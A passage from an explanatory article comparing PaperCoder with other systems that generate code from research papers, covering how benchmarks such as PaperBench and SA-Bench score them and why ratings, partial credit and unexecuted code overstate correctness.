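The test measures closeness to the official results, which favors PaperRepro because it keeps revising its code to bring its results closer to the published ones. Without feedback from running the code, its gap was about 50% in the two fields where the team tried this, not far below PaperCoder's. Both comparisons come from makers of rival systems, but both sets of experiments indicate that much of PaperCoder's disadvantage comes from never running the code it writes.

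Seo and colleagues want to give researchers a faithful starting point, and say that reproducing the results is not their main focus. They also argue that setting up the software is easier for a person than reconstructing an algorithm from prose. PaperCoder does well by that aim, since it gives a researcher a structured draft for about a dollar. But researchers can't use the draft to confirm or refute the paper's results until someone has checked it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, says that code that compiles is much weaker evidence than code that reproduces the paper's numbers.

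### Ratings and pass rates

PaperCoder's ratings therefore can't be compared with the best model's 39% in SciReplicate-Bench, where a function fails if any of its outputs is wrong. Code earns partial credit in a rating, and because the scale runs from 1 to 5, even the worst code gets a fifth of the maximum. If the scale is converted so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1, a rating of 3.7 becomes 0.68.

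Partial credit makes a large difference when scoring something as big as a repository. Suppose a program has ten parts and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The average score is 80%, but the whole program is right only 11% of the time. The other favourable numbers don't require a correct program either. A program can win comparisons, as happened in 22 of 25 cases, by being better than the alternatives, and users can still save a lot of typing by starting from a program that doesn't work.

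PaperCoder scores lower on PaperBench's rubrics. On Code-Dev, which doesn't run the code, it scored 45% with o3-mini and 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while PaperBench's own IterativeAgent scaffold scored 16% and 28% with the same models. With o1, IterativeAgent scored higher, at 43% compared with 38% for a single run of PaperCoder, but it cost $400 per paper and PaperCoder cost about $9. On ten papers from the full PaperBench, which also grades running the code and matching the results, PaperCoder scored 28.5% and IterativeAgent 11%. A model debugged the programs that crashed.

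### Stricter tests and newer systems

*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) breaks 30 papers from 2025 into 1,491 specific claims about the implementation, such as a batch size, a formula or the order of two training steps. GPT-5.5 reads the generated code and scores each claim from 0 to 1. Its scores agreed with those of human checkers on about 87% of a sample of 200.

| Model | Basic agent | PaperCoder | OpenHands |
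|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.272 | 0.301 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.268 | 0.241 | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.150 | 0.256 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o | 0.081 | 0.197 | 0.082 |

PaperCoder still led in August 2026. Paired with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it scored 0.301, the highest of the twelve combinations but low compared with its earlier ratings. It did best on numerical settings (0.47) and worst on the experimental protocol (0.21), where a single claim may require a whole dataset or a competing method. Across all twelve combinations, 39% of the scores were zero. In about two-fifths of those cases, the code used the right names but did something else, which a quick reader would miss.

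PaperCoder more than doubled GPT-4o's score, added little to Claude's and slightly lowered DeepSeek's. Hu and colleagues think that strong models already plan well and that a fixed pipeline hinders them. They also point out that PaperCoder never checks its code against the specifications it extracted.

Newer systems do check their code, and they score much higher on PaperBench Code-Dev. *ReproAgent* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), from the team behind SA-Bench, reports 73.7% for a system that turns a paper into a list of requirements and audits the code against it. PaperCoder scored 45%, but it used o3-mini, a far older model than ReproAgent's Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Gemini 3 Flash, ReproAgent scored only 39.7%. Its design does help, since a basic agent with Gemini 3 Flash scored 19.3%, but these results don't show how PaperCoder would do with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

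*DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that revises its plan as the repository grows. The paper reports a score of 75.1% with GPT-5.4 on Code-Dev, where a judge reads the code but nobody runs it. The researchers took some of the competing systems' scores from earlier papers and warn against treating the comparison as strict. On three papers in Code-Dev, DeepRepro also scored 5.4 points higher than the best attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning.
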